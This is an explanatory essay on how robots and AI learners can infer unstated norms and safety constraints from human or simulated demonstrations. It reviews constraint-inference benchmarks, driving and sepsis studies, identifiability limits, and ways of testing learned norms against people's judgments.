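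A constraint that permits too much can be harder to notice than one that makes a robot refuse. If none of the porter's deliveries took him near the chapel, his recordings are fully consistent with a constraint that permits wheeling a bed through a funeral. A robot with that constraint could match his safety on every route he ever took and still interrupt a funeral on its first delivery to the far side of the chapel. Theorem 3.1 alone therefore does not support premise 5, although Kim and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, demonstrations of enough different tasks can make the learned constraint safe on new ones.

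### How people learn the scope of a rule

People routinely learn rules that nobody has stated to them in full. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, point out that outside the law hardly anyone spells out the whole scope of a rule. When young children receive explicit moral instruction, it is mostly "no!" or "don't!", yet they still work out much about whom a rule applies to and what it covers.

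*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) explains this as statistical learning. It relies on the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. When several hypotheses fit the evidence, the principle favours the one that allows the fewest possibilities, and does so more strongly with each example. May's *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023) illustrates it with a friend who secretly picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times without getting more than five. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as the ten-sided one to have done so.

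The same calculation applies to rules. Suppose one rule permits 10 kinds of act, another permits those 10 and 10 more, and a child sees five acts that fit both. If people pick acts at random from those permitted, the probability of any particular five is (1/10)⁵ under the narrower rule and (1/20)⁵ under the broader one. The first probability is 2⁵, or 32, times the second, so a child who began by thinking the two rules equally likely should now be about 97% confident in the narrower one.

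In this example the narrower rule is stricter because it permits less. When the examples are violations, the size principle favours the rule that forbids less, which is how Nichols and his co-authors used it. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about their experiments, participants who saw people break a rule by causing some outcome extended the rule to other acts and outcomes. They did not extend it to people who merely failed to prevent an outcome.

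A porter who has learned "don't leave a bed across the fire door" can ignore a bed that somebody else left there, but one who has learned "keep the fire door clear" must move it. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017), participants inferred the narrower, act-based kind of rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. By the size principle alone, one example is only weak evidence for the narrower rule. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people already expect rules to be about what someone does, because most of the rules they have learned are like that.

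Partington and colleagues tested the principle more directly with 480 adults. Participants saw two invented groups, with four members of one group marked as breaking a rule by wearing something such as a ribbon. When that group made up 20% of the population, participants judged 28% of the time that a member of the other group wearing the same item also broke the rule. The figure rose to 48% when that group made up 80% of the population. If the rule applied to everyone, four violations would be very unlikely to come only from a small minority, and participants took this into account.

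Participants responded to the proportions much less than the size principle alone would suggest. With independent draws and no initial preference between the rules, four violations from a 20% minority favour the narrower rule by 625 to 1 (5⁴). Yet participants confined the rule to the minority in only 54% of the trials the researchers could classify. In a second study with 120 children, those aged seven and eight also used the proportions, while those aged five and six mostly applied the rule to everyone.

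The researchers told these learners which acts were against the rule, which is help that inverse constraint learning lacks. May makes a similar point about Nichols's theory as a whole, that the learner's evidence is mainly what parents or society call a violation. The porter's recordings contain no such labels. The experiments therefore show that people can work out the unstated scope of a rule once someone has pointed to violations, but not that they can discover the rule from good conduct alone.

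People also need a default for acts that no rule mentions. Nichols, in *Rational rules*, gives a statistical account of how people come to believe that whatever isn't prohibited is permitted. As May explains, the account relies on pedagogical sampling, in which a teacher chooses examples because of what they will teach the learner. A child can reasonably assume that a parent who lists forbidden things would have mentioned any other important ones. The porter was delivering beds rather than choosing examples for a robot, so his silence about an act is much weaker evidence that it's allowed.

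His recordings don't fit the assumption of random sampling either. Suppose the learner already knows that the ward is forbidden. If porters chose at random among permitted routes, five corridor trips in a row would favour a ban on the outside route by 32 to 1. But if the porter reliably takes the quickest permitted route, his five trips are almost no evidence either way, as in the earlier worked example.

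## How to tell whether an unstated norm has been learned

Suppose a learner studies recordings of a hospital porter and infers that nobody may approach a bed from behind. A researcher can't check this by asking the porter, because he has never noticed the norms he follows. Researchers usually avoid this problem by choosing a constraint themselves for a simulated task, training an artificial demonstrator to obey it, and testing whether the learner can recover it from the demonstrations. This gives a clear score, but it tests only norms that somebody could put into words.

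### Planted limits

In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) built what they call the first benchmark for the field. They explain that recordings of real drivers can't serve as the demonstrations because nobody knows exactly which constraints those drivers obey.

Five of their tasks use simulated robots, each with a limit on how far it may go in one direction. The rewards make breaking the limit worthwhile. In the pendulum task, for example, a cart balancing a pole earns ten times as much per step at −0.01 or further left, but it may not go beyond −0.015, so it does best within the limit by staying in a strip 0.005 wide. A learner will lose most of the reward if it forbids too much, and break the limit if it forbids too little.

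Liu and colleagues first checked that the limits were binding. Agents with no information about the limits tended to break them for extra reward, while informed agents generally kept to them and earned less. The informed agents then produced the demonstrations, and the researchers discarded any run that broke a limit. They compared their own method, which infers a range of possible constraints rather than a single one, with three others.

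| Task | Planted limit | Test runs breaking it, their method | Test runs breaking it, other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged "half-cheetah" | Position at least −3 | 0% | 0–47% |
| Four-legged "ant" | Position at least −3 | 2% | 0% |
| Pendulum | Position at least −0.015 | 39% | 58–100% |
| Two-legged walker | Position at least −3 | 7% | 0–19% |
| Swimmer | Position at most 0.5 | 59% | 42–88% |
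| Highway speed | At most 40 m/s | 24% | 14–33% |
| Highway distance | At least 20 m | 31% | 19–41% |

No method did best in every test, and some violation rates are high for rules that consist of one number. A low violation rate can also be misleading. The method with the fewest violations on the highway drove off the road far more often than the others and earned much less reward.

The highway tasks use 3,041 scenarios from recordings of German motorway traffic. An artificial agent drives one car while the others follow their recorded paths. Trained agents produced the demonstrations here too, although one passage describes the tasks as learning constraints from human drivers' trajectories. The human recordings supplied the surrounding traffic and the starting speed of the agent's car. The violation rates measure how often an agent broke the planted limits, so they don't test whether the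 learner found any limit that the human drivers followed.

The planted limits also did not come from how people drive. Liu and colleagues tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, closer to the legal limits in most countries, but in many scenarios the car was already going faster when the agent took over. They also tried a minimum distance of 60 m, which matches the recommended two-second gap at the average speed of about 30 m/s. Even an agent that knew this rule often left the road to keep its distance. They settled on 20 m, a gap of two-thirds of a second at that speed.

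Matching the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't guarantee a correct constraint either. On a set of small grids, most of the methods learned to behave much like the demonstrator, but the constraints they inferred differed markedly from the planted ones and usually forbade too much. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) reports behavioural match and constraint error separately. On its version of the half-cheetah task, an earlier method matched the demonstrator's movements more closely than the paper's own method did (a dissimilarity of 7.5 against 10.2, though both varied a lot between runs), but the earlier method's constraint error was much larger, at 0.35 against 0.05.

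Real demonstrators also break their own norms, as a porter might when he leaves a bed across the fire door during an emergency. To imitate this, Liu and colleagues added random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. The learners broke the limit more often as this percentage rose. One method performed better than the rest, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80%.

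### Rules about order and new surroundings

A constraint that works only where the demonstrations took place may be little more than a description of them. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) tested whether learned rules about the order of events carry over to new surroundings. Their method, inverse logic-constraint learning, writes constraints in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". That language could express the nurse's norm from the previous section as "don't discuss the diagnosis with relatives until the patient has heard it".

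The method adapts the two-player game of Kim and colleagues. In this version, the constraint player generates candidate formulas by swapping and altering parts of existing ones, and favours short formulas that every demonstration satisfies but the learner's earlier behaviour violates. The search uses no template for the rule's form.

They planted rules in four simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to stay away from red regions throughout and from blue regions until it reached a green one. The recovered formula was very close:

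| | Distance from red | Distance from blue, until green | Counts as reaching green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted rule | above 0.2 | above 0.25 | within 0.08 |
| Recovered rule | above 0.205 | above 0.267 | within 0.081 |

The other tasks were visiting three colours in order, wiping a surface, and fitting a peg into a shallow hole. In the new settings, the agents moved through a larger space with rearranged regions, wiped wavy surfaces, and inserted the peg into holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees. The demonstrations had used tilts of at most 10 degrees.

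In these new settings, the five other methods broke the planted rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except that one of them broke the wiping rule less often but frequently got stuck at the start. ILCL had the lowest violation rate in every task, but still broke the peg rule in 63.3% of runs.

This last figure combines two kinds of failure, because the learner may have inferred the wrong rule or the agent may have failed to obey the right one. Cho and colleagues partly separated them by taking one example formula from each task and looking only at runs that obeyed it. Of those runs, 11.2% broke the planted rule in the peg task, and between 0% and 18.5% did so in the other tasks. Much of the failure in the peg task therefore seems to come from how the agent controls its movements. Most violations in that task were also small, and the scoring counts a run as failed if it breaks the rule at any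 moment.

Cho and colleagues also transferred a constraint learned in simulation to a real robot arm. After four hours of further training for each experiment, the arm inserted the peg into holes tilted at −25, 60 and 90 degrees while keeping stable contact.

These results are good evidence that a learned limit can carry over to a new setting. But the researchers gave every method measurements related to the planted rule, such as the distance to the nearest red region. Nobody could choose measurements this way for a norm they can't state.

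### Limits inferred from drivers and doctors

Gaurav and colleagues came closer to a tacit norm by inferring limits from the benchmark's recordings of German highway driving without planting a rule. They looked for a limit on how close a car may get to the one in front at a given speed.

With their method and two others, the inferred minimum gap grew with speed. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), it was roughly 60 to 80 m between the centres of the two cars, or three to four seconds of driving. Near 40 m/s, it was 125 to 150 m with their method and 160 to 180 m with the others. The pattern is plausible, and a driver who keeps a longer gap at higher speed may never have expressed it as a number.

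The figures are harder to interpret as a norm. At 20 m/s, a two-second gap is 40 m, so the learned limit forbids distances that ordinary safety advice allows. It is also three to four times the 20 m limit that Liu and colleagues imposed on traffic from the same recordings. The drivers may have preferred more room than they thought anyone was obliged to leave.

Gaurav and colleagues had no known true constraint to compare against, so they checked whether the learned constraint permitted what the recorded drivers had done. Their method forbade less of the drivers' behaviour than the other two methods did. A good constraint should pass this check, but a constraint that permitted everything would pass it too.

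They also inferred a constraint from recordings of lane changes. It discouraged drivers from steering away from the lane they were trying to enter, which the researchers considered reasonable. They in effect relied on their own ability to recognize a sensible driving rule, but they knew which result came from their method. Most drivers could also have easily stated this rule.

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) uses intensive-care records of doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Doctors are a promising source of tacit norms because they adjust doses to the patient's history in ways that a fixed cap can't capture. In these records, they gave different doses to patients whose current measurements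 were the same.

Fang and colleagues could not experiment on patients, so they trained a model on doctors' records and used it to generate treatment sequences with unrealistically high rewards. They treated these sequences as examples of violations and the doctors' records as examples of good conduct. They contrasted the two to learn a cost function that depends on the whole course of treatment.

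Patients with higher learned costs died more often, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of medical decisions. But the cost also rose with lactate levels and a standard organ failure score, both of which indicate how ill a patient is. Very ill patients die more often even when their doctors do nothing wrong, so we can't tell from this result whether the cost detects breaches of a medical norm or severe illness.

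Fang and colleagues also compared the learned cost with stated alternatives. They selected equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died, then took the half whose actual doses were closest to what a trained policy would have given. The score is the share of that half who survived, so a policy unrelated to survival should score about 50%.

| Cost used in training | Score, best-performing training method | Score, a method where the learned cost did worse |
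|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 49.4% |
| Written by the researchers | 57.8% | 53.7% |
| Written by a language model | 56.4% | 57.9% |
| Learned from the doctors | 60.0% | 54.5% |

The learned cost function did best with three of the four training methods, although its lead over using no cost function was about one percentage point in the strongest case. With the fourth, the cost function written by a language model did better. These comparisons only modestly support the idea that the records contain restraint that nobody had managed to write down.

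The doses raise a further doubt about whether the learned limit is the doctors' own. Fang and colleagues count a vasopressor dose above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute as unsafe. The doctors exceeded that 2.27% of the time, and an ordinary reinforcement learner recommended exceeding it 7.44% of the time. The policy trained with the learned cost never recommended more than 0.11, near the bottom of the typical range of 0.1 to 0.2. This is a much stricter limit than the doctors followed, whether or not it is better medicine. The policy trained with the researchers' hand-written cost also avoided unsafe doses, but only because it never gave the drug.

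These doses are hard to reconcile with another result. Fang and colleagues report a root-mean-square difference of 1.13 between their policy's vasopressor doses and the doctors', compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. If their policy's doses never exceeded 0.11, the difference could be at most 0.43, so the two results can't describe the same policy on the same data and scale.

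Walking through a crowd could be an even better test, since few people can say how closely they may pass a stranger. But researchers who teach robots to move among people often use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward instead of a constraint. *Learning Social Navigation from Demonstrations with Conditional Neural Processes* (2022) describes it as one of the most popular approaches, and *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a more recent example. A robot with such a reward might still cut between two people in conversation if it was running late enough. Scobee and Sastry did infer constraints from people walking across a room, but the learner had to find an obstacle on the floor.

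### Asking people to recognize a breach

People who can't state a norm can often tell when someone has broken it, as hospital staff might if a new porter whistled outside the mortuary. Linguists test proposed rules of grammar in a similar way, by asking native speakers whether a sentence sounds right. Researchers could test a learned constraint by comparing what it forbids with what members of the relevant community object to.

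For the porter, researchers could show 200 short videos of people approaching hospital beds to staff and patients who don't know what the constraint forbids or what the study is about. Working separately, the judges would say whether they would object to each approach, without having to give a reason. They should also say whether it was merely unusual, because people don't criticize every departure from a habit.

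The videos should include actions that no demonstrator took, since constraints that fit the same recordings can differ on those actions. Closely matched pairs would be especially useful. For example, a porter might take the same path to the same bed in both videos, with the patient facing him in one and facing the wall in the other. If the judges object only to the second video and the constraint treats both alike, the learner has probably picked up a rule about routes instead of one about whether the patient can see the porter.

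Raw agreement would be a poor score, because most conduct is acceptable. Suppose the judges object to 20 of the 200 videos. The learned constraint forbids 30, including 15 of those 20, so it agrees with the judges on 180 videos, or 90%. A constraint that forbids nothing also agrees with them on 90%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

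Given how often the judges object and how often the learned constraint flags a case, chance alone would produce 78% agreement, so κ is (0.90 − 0.78) / 0.22, or about 0.55. For the constraint that forbids nothing, κ is zero. Researchers should report the five missed breaches and the 15 false alarms separately, because one kind of error may matter much more than the other. They should also measure how well the judges agree with one another. If experienced porters differ about a case, researchers should not expect the constraint to settle it.

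To test whether the norm is tacit, the researchers could ask a separate group of porters to write down the rules for approaching a bed. If those rules match the judges' objections as well as the learned constraint does, the porters could state the norm, and inferring it from behaviour added nothing. The learned constraint would have to do clearly better to show that it had captured something the porters couldn't put into words.

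The highway limits would be easy to test first. Drivers could watch clips with gaps of one, two, three and four seconds and say which ones they would object to. If they accepted two seconds without hesitation, the inferred limit of three to four seconds would look like a preference for extra room. The clips should also vary in speed, traffic and weather. In an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, a small gap is acceptable when merging onto a motorway in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but not at high speed in bad weather. For the sepsis study, doctors could judge individual treatment decisions without being told whether the patient survived, since knowing about a death could make a reasonable dose look reckless.

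None of the driving, clinical or robot results above includes a comparison of this kind. Strong agreement would show that the constraint separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct much as the community does, in situations like those the judges saw. It wouldn't show that the constraint does so on the same basis. Judges also can't offer much guidance on situations too unfamiliar for them to react to reliably.

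Disagreement would be harder to interpret. The learner may have made a mistake, or people may not live up to their own norms. Drivers who object to tailgating sometimes do it themselves, and a constraint inferred accurately from their driving would permit it. The learner would then disagree with the judges because it was trained on how people drive, and the judges were describing how they think people should drive.

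If people have to judge videos anyway to test a learned constraint, researchers could train a classifier on those judgments and skip the demonstrations. A fair test would therefore compare the constraint with a classifier trained on a few hundred such judgments, scoring both on the same unseen videos. If the classifier did as well, there would be little reason to infer the norm from behaviour.

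## What experts avoided and what they were forbidden

A year of recordings of the hospital porter would leave out far more acts than it contains. A learner has to work out which of these omissions reflect a prohibition, and there are at least five reasons why the porter might never have done something:

- It is forbidden. He never leaves a bed across the fire door.
- It would gain him nothing. He never takes a bed for a lap of the car park on the way to X-ray.
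- It is impossible. He never takes a bed down the spiral staircase, because it wouldn't fit.
- He hasn't thought of it. A goods lift behind the kitchen would save him three minutes on some trips, but it has never occurred to him to use it.
- Nothing called for it. He has never taken a patient to the helipad, because no patient needed to go there that year.

With an accurate reward function, the learner can identify the lap of the car park as pointless, and with an accurate model of beds and staircases, it can rule out the spiral staircase as impossible. The goods lift would have saved time, and the learner usually treats the porter's choices as good ones, so it wrongly infers that the lift is forbidden. It can make the same mistake when a porter avoids a route out of habit. The recordings contain no evidence about whether the helipad is forbidden.

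An expert may also avoid an action for two reasons at once. Hospital porters are forbidden to wheel a bed through a funeral, but on most days they would also gain nothing by doing so. A learner that attributes the omission only to lack of gain identifies a real reason but misses the norm.

### Why a limit that doesn't bind leaves no trace

Suppose the porter chooses a speed x, in kilometres per hour, for pushing a bed, and his reward is −(x − 3)². Without a limit he does best at 3 km/h. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard result in optimization, describe how a limit affects such a choice. If f(x) is the reward and the rule is g(x) ≤ 0, the best permissible x satisfies:

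f′(x) = λ g′(x)

λ ≥ 0

λ g(x) = 0

The multiplier λ is the rate at which the reward would rise if someone relaxed the limit slightly. The last condition means that either the choice lies exactly at the limit or the multiplier is zero.

| True limit | Porter's speed | Multiplier | Limits that fit his behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km/h | 2 km/h | 2 | 2 km/h only |
| 5 km/h | 3 km/h | 0 | Any limit of 3 km/h or more, or none |

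With a limit of 2, the slope of the reward at the porter's speed is −2(2 − 3) = 2, so the multiplier is 2. He would go faster if he could, since a limit of 2.1 would raise his reward from −1 to −0.81. An observer who knows his reward can therefore infer the limit from his speed. With a limit of 5, he stays at 3, where g(x) is −2, so the multiplier is zero. He would do the same under a limit of 4 or 50, so even a thousand more recordings at 3 km/h wouldn't help the observer tell these limits apart.

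Even in the first case, the observer needs to know the porter's reward, because a porter who preferred 2 km/h would behave the same way without a limit.

The KKT conditions compare a choice only with its close neighbours, but the same point applies to choices between separate options, such as routes. If the best option overall is permitted, it is also the best permitted option, so a perfect optimizer can choose it with or without the rule. In the three-route example, the ban on the ward can be detected from the choice only because the ward would otherwise have been the best route.

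Real people are less consistent, so even a limit they rarely approach can leave weak evidence in their behaviour. Suppose the porter's speed varies, with the chance of each speed proportional to the exponential of its reward. Without a limit, he would go faster than 5 km/h on about 0.23% of trips. A hundred trips that all stayed below 5 km/h would therefore favour a 5 km/h limit over no limit by only 1.26 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 1,300 trips for that limit and nearly four trillion for a limit of 8 km/h.

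### Serious prohibitions are often the hardest to see

Experts seldom come near breaking the gravest prohibitions. Often, like the pathology staff, they have no wish to. Precautions also keep them away.

For example, suppose a drug stops the heart if a nurse injects it undiluted. A sensible hospital locks the concentrate in the pharmacy and sends diluted bags to the wards. Recordings from the wards will contain no undiluted injections, but a learner could conclude that this is only because the nurses never had the concentrate. Institutions are likely to take more of these precautions against more harmful acts, and each precaution makes the prohibition harder to detect from behaviour.

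There are exceptions. Surgeons don't operate on a competent adult who refuses, even to save the patient's life. This prohibition is serious, and it binds whenever a patient refuses an operation the surgeon recommends. A learner could find it if the recordings included refusals and its reward function rewarded saving lives.

### How much of a binding constraint is recoverable

Even when a constraint binds, demonstrations may reveal only part of it. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) work out some of the limits on what can be learned in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They divide the space of possible situations into cells. Every cell on a demonstrated path must be safe, and any more efficient path that obeys the known rules must cross at least one unsafe cell, or the demonstrator would have taken it. The learner then looks for every set of unsafe cells that fits these facts. A cell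 is certainly unsafe only if all of those sets include it.

In a small example, a demonstrator crosses a grid of 25 cells by the shortest safe path. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of unsafe cells. Four demonstrations cut these to 256, and ruling out sets that would have allowed a shorter path leaves three. The three differ only in whether one of two cells, the other or both are unsafe. No further demonstration could settle this, because no choice of start and goal has a path shorter than the safe one that crosses only one of the two.

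Chou and colleagues also prove a more general limit. When a path scores better than the expert's, the method can prove that a particular state on it is unsafe only if every other state on the path is known to be safe. The unsafe state must therefore be within one step of a safe one. If a robot moves at most half a metre per step, the method can identify with certainty at most the outermost half metre of an unsafe region. If the robot moves continuously, the method can identify only the boundary with certainty.

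Suppose the demonstrators always walk round a pond. The learner may establish that the edge is off limits, but it can't rule out an island in the middle where walking is allowed. Similarly, a learner could be sure that the porter may not hold a patient slightly harder than he does, yet have no proof that a much harder hold is forbidden.

Often the learner can't even establish the whole edge of the forbidden region. If the demonstrator minimizes distance, the learner can infer nothing from a straight path, because there is no shorter path to rule out. Inference from human demonstrators is weaker still. When Chou and colleagues used people's steering in a driving simulator, they treated an alternative path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of the cost of the person's own path. Above that threshold, the probability that an alternative was unsafe fell to zero as the two costs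 became equal. The inferred region had the largest error of any in their experiments.

Knowing the form of the constraint removes much of this difficulty. A follow-up, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019), shows that a learner can then draw conclusions about states well beyond the edge, including states no demonstration visited. If the learner knows that the rule about force is "no harder than some amount", then once it knows one hold is forbidden, it can infer that every harder hold is forbidden too. In one of the earlier experiments, a single path over hilly ground was enough to recover the steepest slope a robot could safely climb, but the researchers had told the learner to look at slope. For a tacit norm, somebody would have to know what kind of rule it was before the learner could find it.

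### Many tasks with one constraint

A shortcut that doesn't help with one task may help with another, so demonstrations of varied tasks should reveal more of a shared constraint. Kim and colleagues tested this with their simulated ant in a maze. The ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. The ten tasks had different goals, and the demonstrators were simulated experts trained with the true walls.

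A learner trained on a single task inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then averaging them or taking their maximum also failed. One constraint trained on all ten tasks together came close to the real maze, and the learner using it matched the experts' reward and safety.

Variety in experts and goals helps. If one expert avoids a square for no particular reason, another may cross it and show that it's safe. And when the goals change, different walls block the ant's shortest path, so more of the walls affect its route. Variety would help less in learning the norm against wheeling a bed through a funeral, because very few errands would make that worthwhile.

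In the single-task experiments, where the researchers had fixed the form of the limit, the error rounded to 0.000 for the ant's position and was 0.006 for its speed. A version of Chou and colleagues' method had errors of 0.311 and 0.246. The comparison isn't entirely fair to that method. The original searches over individual paths, which is impractical for tasks of over a thousand steps, so Kim and colleagues had to use a search over policies instead.

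Lemma 3.2 in the same paper gives a condition for identifying a constraint completely. Let ρ(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. If the policy presses right up against a cost limit of zero, then

Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) = 0

where the sum covers every pair of state and action. Each such policy gives the learner one equation in the unknown costs c. A policy with room to spare gives only an inequality, which is much less informative. The lemma asks for as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each must be optimal for its task and press against the constraint, and none may be a mixture of the others. On a hospital map with 500 locations and four directions of movement, that would mean 2,000 different policies.

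The lemma also needs a small correction. It uses only the differences between the policies' time shares. Because each policy's shares add up to one, adding the same amount to every cost fits those differences equally well. To determine the costs up to scale, the learner must also use the fact that each policy's total cost is exactly zero, and enough of the equations must be independent.

Kim and colleagues call these assumptions quite strong, and they offer a weaker guarantee. It applies when tasks arrive at random from a fixed range, the experts are safe on average, and the true constraint is among the candidates. After seeing enough tasks, the learner will on average be nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks from that range, and earn nearly as much reward. It doesn't have to learn whether a state is forbidden if it will never have a reason to visit that state.

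A learner can have high average safety and still fail in the rare cases that matter most. If one errand in 10,000 makes it tempting to break a serious rule, a learner that has seen 100 errands has only about a 1% chance of having seen such an errand. Ignoring the rule would also barely lower its average safety, because the theorem caps the penalty for any single step at 1, however terrible the act.

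### Forbidding whatever nobody did

A more cautious approach is to forbid everything the demonstrations don't contain. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, do this without inferring any reward. Their learner treats an action as obligatory if it is the only one it has seen in a given state, and as permissible if it is one of several. It treats every other action as forbidden unless it receives instruction or evidence to the contrary. They concede that an action missing from the demonstrations may merely be inferior, and that a seemingly obligatory action may just be the best available.

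In their simulated supermarket, a trained agent fetched a basket 1,000 times from random starting points. The learner had to choose a move in 349 places, and in 278 of them it concluded that one particular move was obligatory, although real shoppers have no such obligations.

The learner also compared two complete shopping trips to find more general rules. It concluded that a shopper must get a basket, put food in it, pay, and leave. Paying is a norm, but the other rules mostly describe what the two trips had in common. For example, a shopper who finds nothing she wants may leave with an empty basket.

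The restriction did make learning fast. The agent reached the basket on nearly every attempt from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed around 1,500 attempts to become reliable. The restricted agent also broke none of the supermarket's rules, because it only repeated actions that a rule-abiding agent had taken in the same state.

That protection depends on how the learner describes a state. Suppose one porter washes his hands at a sink and then enters an isolation room, while another walks past the sink to the lift. If the state records only a porter's location, the learner could combine the second porter's walk past the sink with the first porter's turn into the isolation room. A porter would have taken each of these steps, but the robot would enter without washing.

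Lindner and colleagues' approach avoids this problem by restricting the learner to mixtures of whole demonstrated policies. A robot could use one porter's policy on half of its trips and the other's on the rest. As long as it kept to one policy for each whole trip, it would never skip the sink on the way to the isolation room.

Both approaches have trouble with unfamiliar situations. Lindner and colleagues' learner can only repeat old behaviour. If chance events put Scheutz and Little's agent in a state that no demonstration reached, it has no permitted action. Scheutz and Little suggest it might use its more general rules to find a way out, or consult a model with background knowledge of the task.

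### Choosing errands that make the limit bind

If limits show only under pressure, researchers could choose tasks that apply it. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) does this for robots that take the shortest permissible path. It represents the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate at each point and how uncertain that estimate is.

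The method draws several plausible constraints from this model. For each one, it finds the point on the boundary where the model is least certain, then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest permissible path is likely to touch the real boundary near that point. It adds the new demonstration to the data and repeats the process. The model learns only from the places where a path touches the boundary, since the rest of the path gives little information about where the boundary is.

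Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. In three simulations of a simple vehicle, they tested the learned constraint on 2,500 points. It classified 99.6% to 100% of them correctly, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% with random choice. On the constraint where both methods were least accurate, this meant 11 errors instead of 127. For a simulated quadcopter, the accuracy was 99.2%, compared with 94.2% with random choice. In most of these experiments, the demonstrator was a program that solved the task with the true constraint built in.

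To apply the idea to a norm, researchers would have to give people tasks that tempt them to break it. They could ask the porter to deliver a bed to the far side of the chapel during a funeral, and see whether he goes round. But they would have to think of the chapel first, and nothing in the porter's earlier recordings would lead them to it. For the gravest prohibitions, the experiment might be unethical. Nobody should give nurses the concentrated drug to see whether they take a fatal shortcut. Researchers could use role play or a simulator instead, although people may behave differently when no patient is at risk.

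### Generating the missing violations

A learner can also generate the tempting alternatives itself. Counterfactual KKT, a method from Zhang and colleagues, does this by creating higher-scoring variations on recorded actions. It also trains the learned constraint to satisfy an approximate form of the KKT conditions on the demonstrations, but those conditions alone provide little information about unsafe behaviour because every demonstration is safe.

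Zhang and colleagues could often recover a limit from the KKT conditions for optimal behaviour when they knew its form and were missing only one number. Using a single demonstration per robot, they recovered a quadcopter's limit of 64 exactly and estimated a half-cheetah's limit of −3 as −2.98. They estimated an ant's limit, also −3, as −2.05, and attribute this error to the ant's demonstrations, which fitted the KKT conditions less well.

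When the constraint's form was unknown, they used the invented violations to train a neural network. Across five simulated robots, policies trained with the learned constraint had between 35% and 97% fewer violations on average than policies from an earlier method that also learned from potentially unsafe data. One simulated ant averaged 2.8 violating steps per 1,000, compared with 87.5 under the earlier method, although the earlier method's results varied widely between runs.

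Like the other methods that look for forgone gains, this one misses norms of restraint against actions that bring no gain. It discards any variation that doesn't score higher than the original, so it would never generate one in which the porter takes a bed into the middle of a funeral if going there gained nothing. It also makes only small random changes to what the demonstrator did, and relies on a learned model of the environment that may be wrong about behavior far from the demonstrations.

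One term in the training objective discourages the learner from placing demonstrations far inside the permitted region. This makes sense for simulated robots that get more reward by working close to the limit. But even a gentle porter's firmest grip may be well below the true limit, and this term would pull the inferred limit down towards his usual grip.

Each approach has to make up for what the demonstrations leave open by assuming something about the reward, the demonstrator or the constraint:

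| Approach | Reward | Demonstrator | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks | Known for each task | Safe on average; optimal for full identification | Among the candidates, and the same in every task |
| Forbid unseen actions | Not needed to infer the rules | Never breaks a norm | Depends only on the recorded state and action |
| Mix demonstrated policies | Demonstrators' rewards not needed | Safe | A limit on average cost that all tasks share |
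| Choose the tasks | Known | Locally optimal | A smooth function of chosen measurements |
| Generate violations | Known | Optimal, at least approximately | Unknown form, but a function of the recorded state and action |

The approaches that rely on forgone gains would miss the norm against wheeling a bed through a funeral unless some errand made that route tempting. The two approaches that restrict a robot to what demonstrators did would keep it away from the funeral, but they would also stop it from taking a patient to the helipad. The porter did neither during the recordings, so the learner needs another source of information to tell that only the funeral route is forbidden.

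## Habits, conventions and principles

Suppose nobody in an office ever sends an email after six, though one sent at eight would often help because the recipient could deal with it first thing in the morning. A learner that scores the staff on how quickly they finish projects would infer a ban from the lost time. Lack of opportunity can't explain the avoidance, since the staff could send an email any evening.

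There may still be no ban. Mia, who works there, may stop sending messages at six out of habit, or because keeping evenings free is fashionable in her industry. She may worry that she writes badly when she's tired, or wrongly believe that the company's server holds late messages until morning. Liu and colleagues describe some constraints as "inherent to the expert's own experience", which would cover both Mia's worry about tired writing and a rule that the whole office shares.

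An AI assistant that sends messages for her can write to her colleagues at eight if the pattern is only a habit, but they will resent the message if it's a norm.

### How people respond to a breach

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart compares a group's habit of going to the cinema on Saturday nights with a rule that men take off their hats in church. Both produce regular behaviour, but nobody is criticised for staying at home on Saturday, whereas a man who keeps his hat on in church can expect criticism that the others think is justified. At least some of them treat the rule as a standard for everyone, themselves included, which Hart calls the internal aspect of rules. According to EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart*, he thought that earlier theorists such as John Austin had missed this aspect and so couldn't distinguish legal authority from an armed robber's demand for money.

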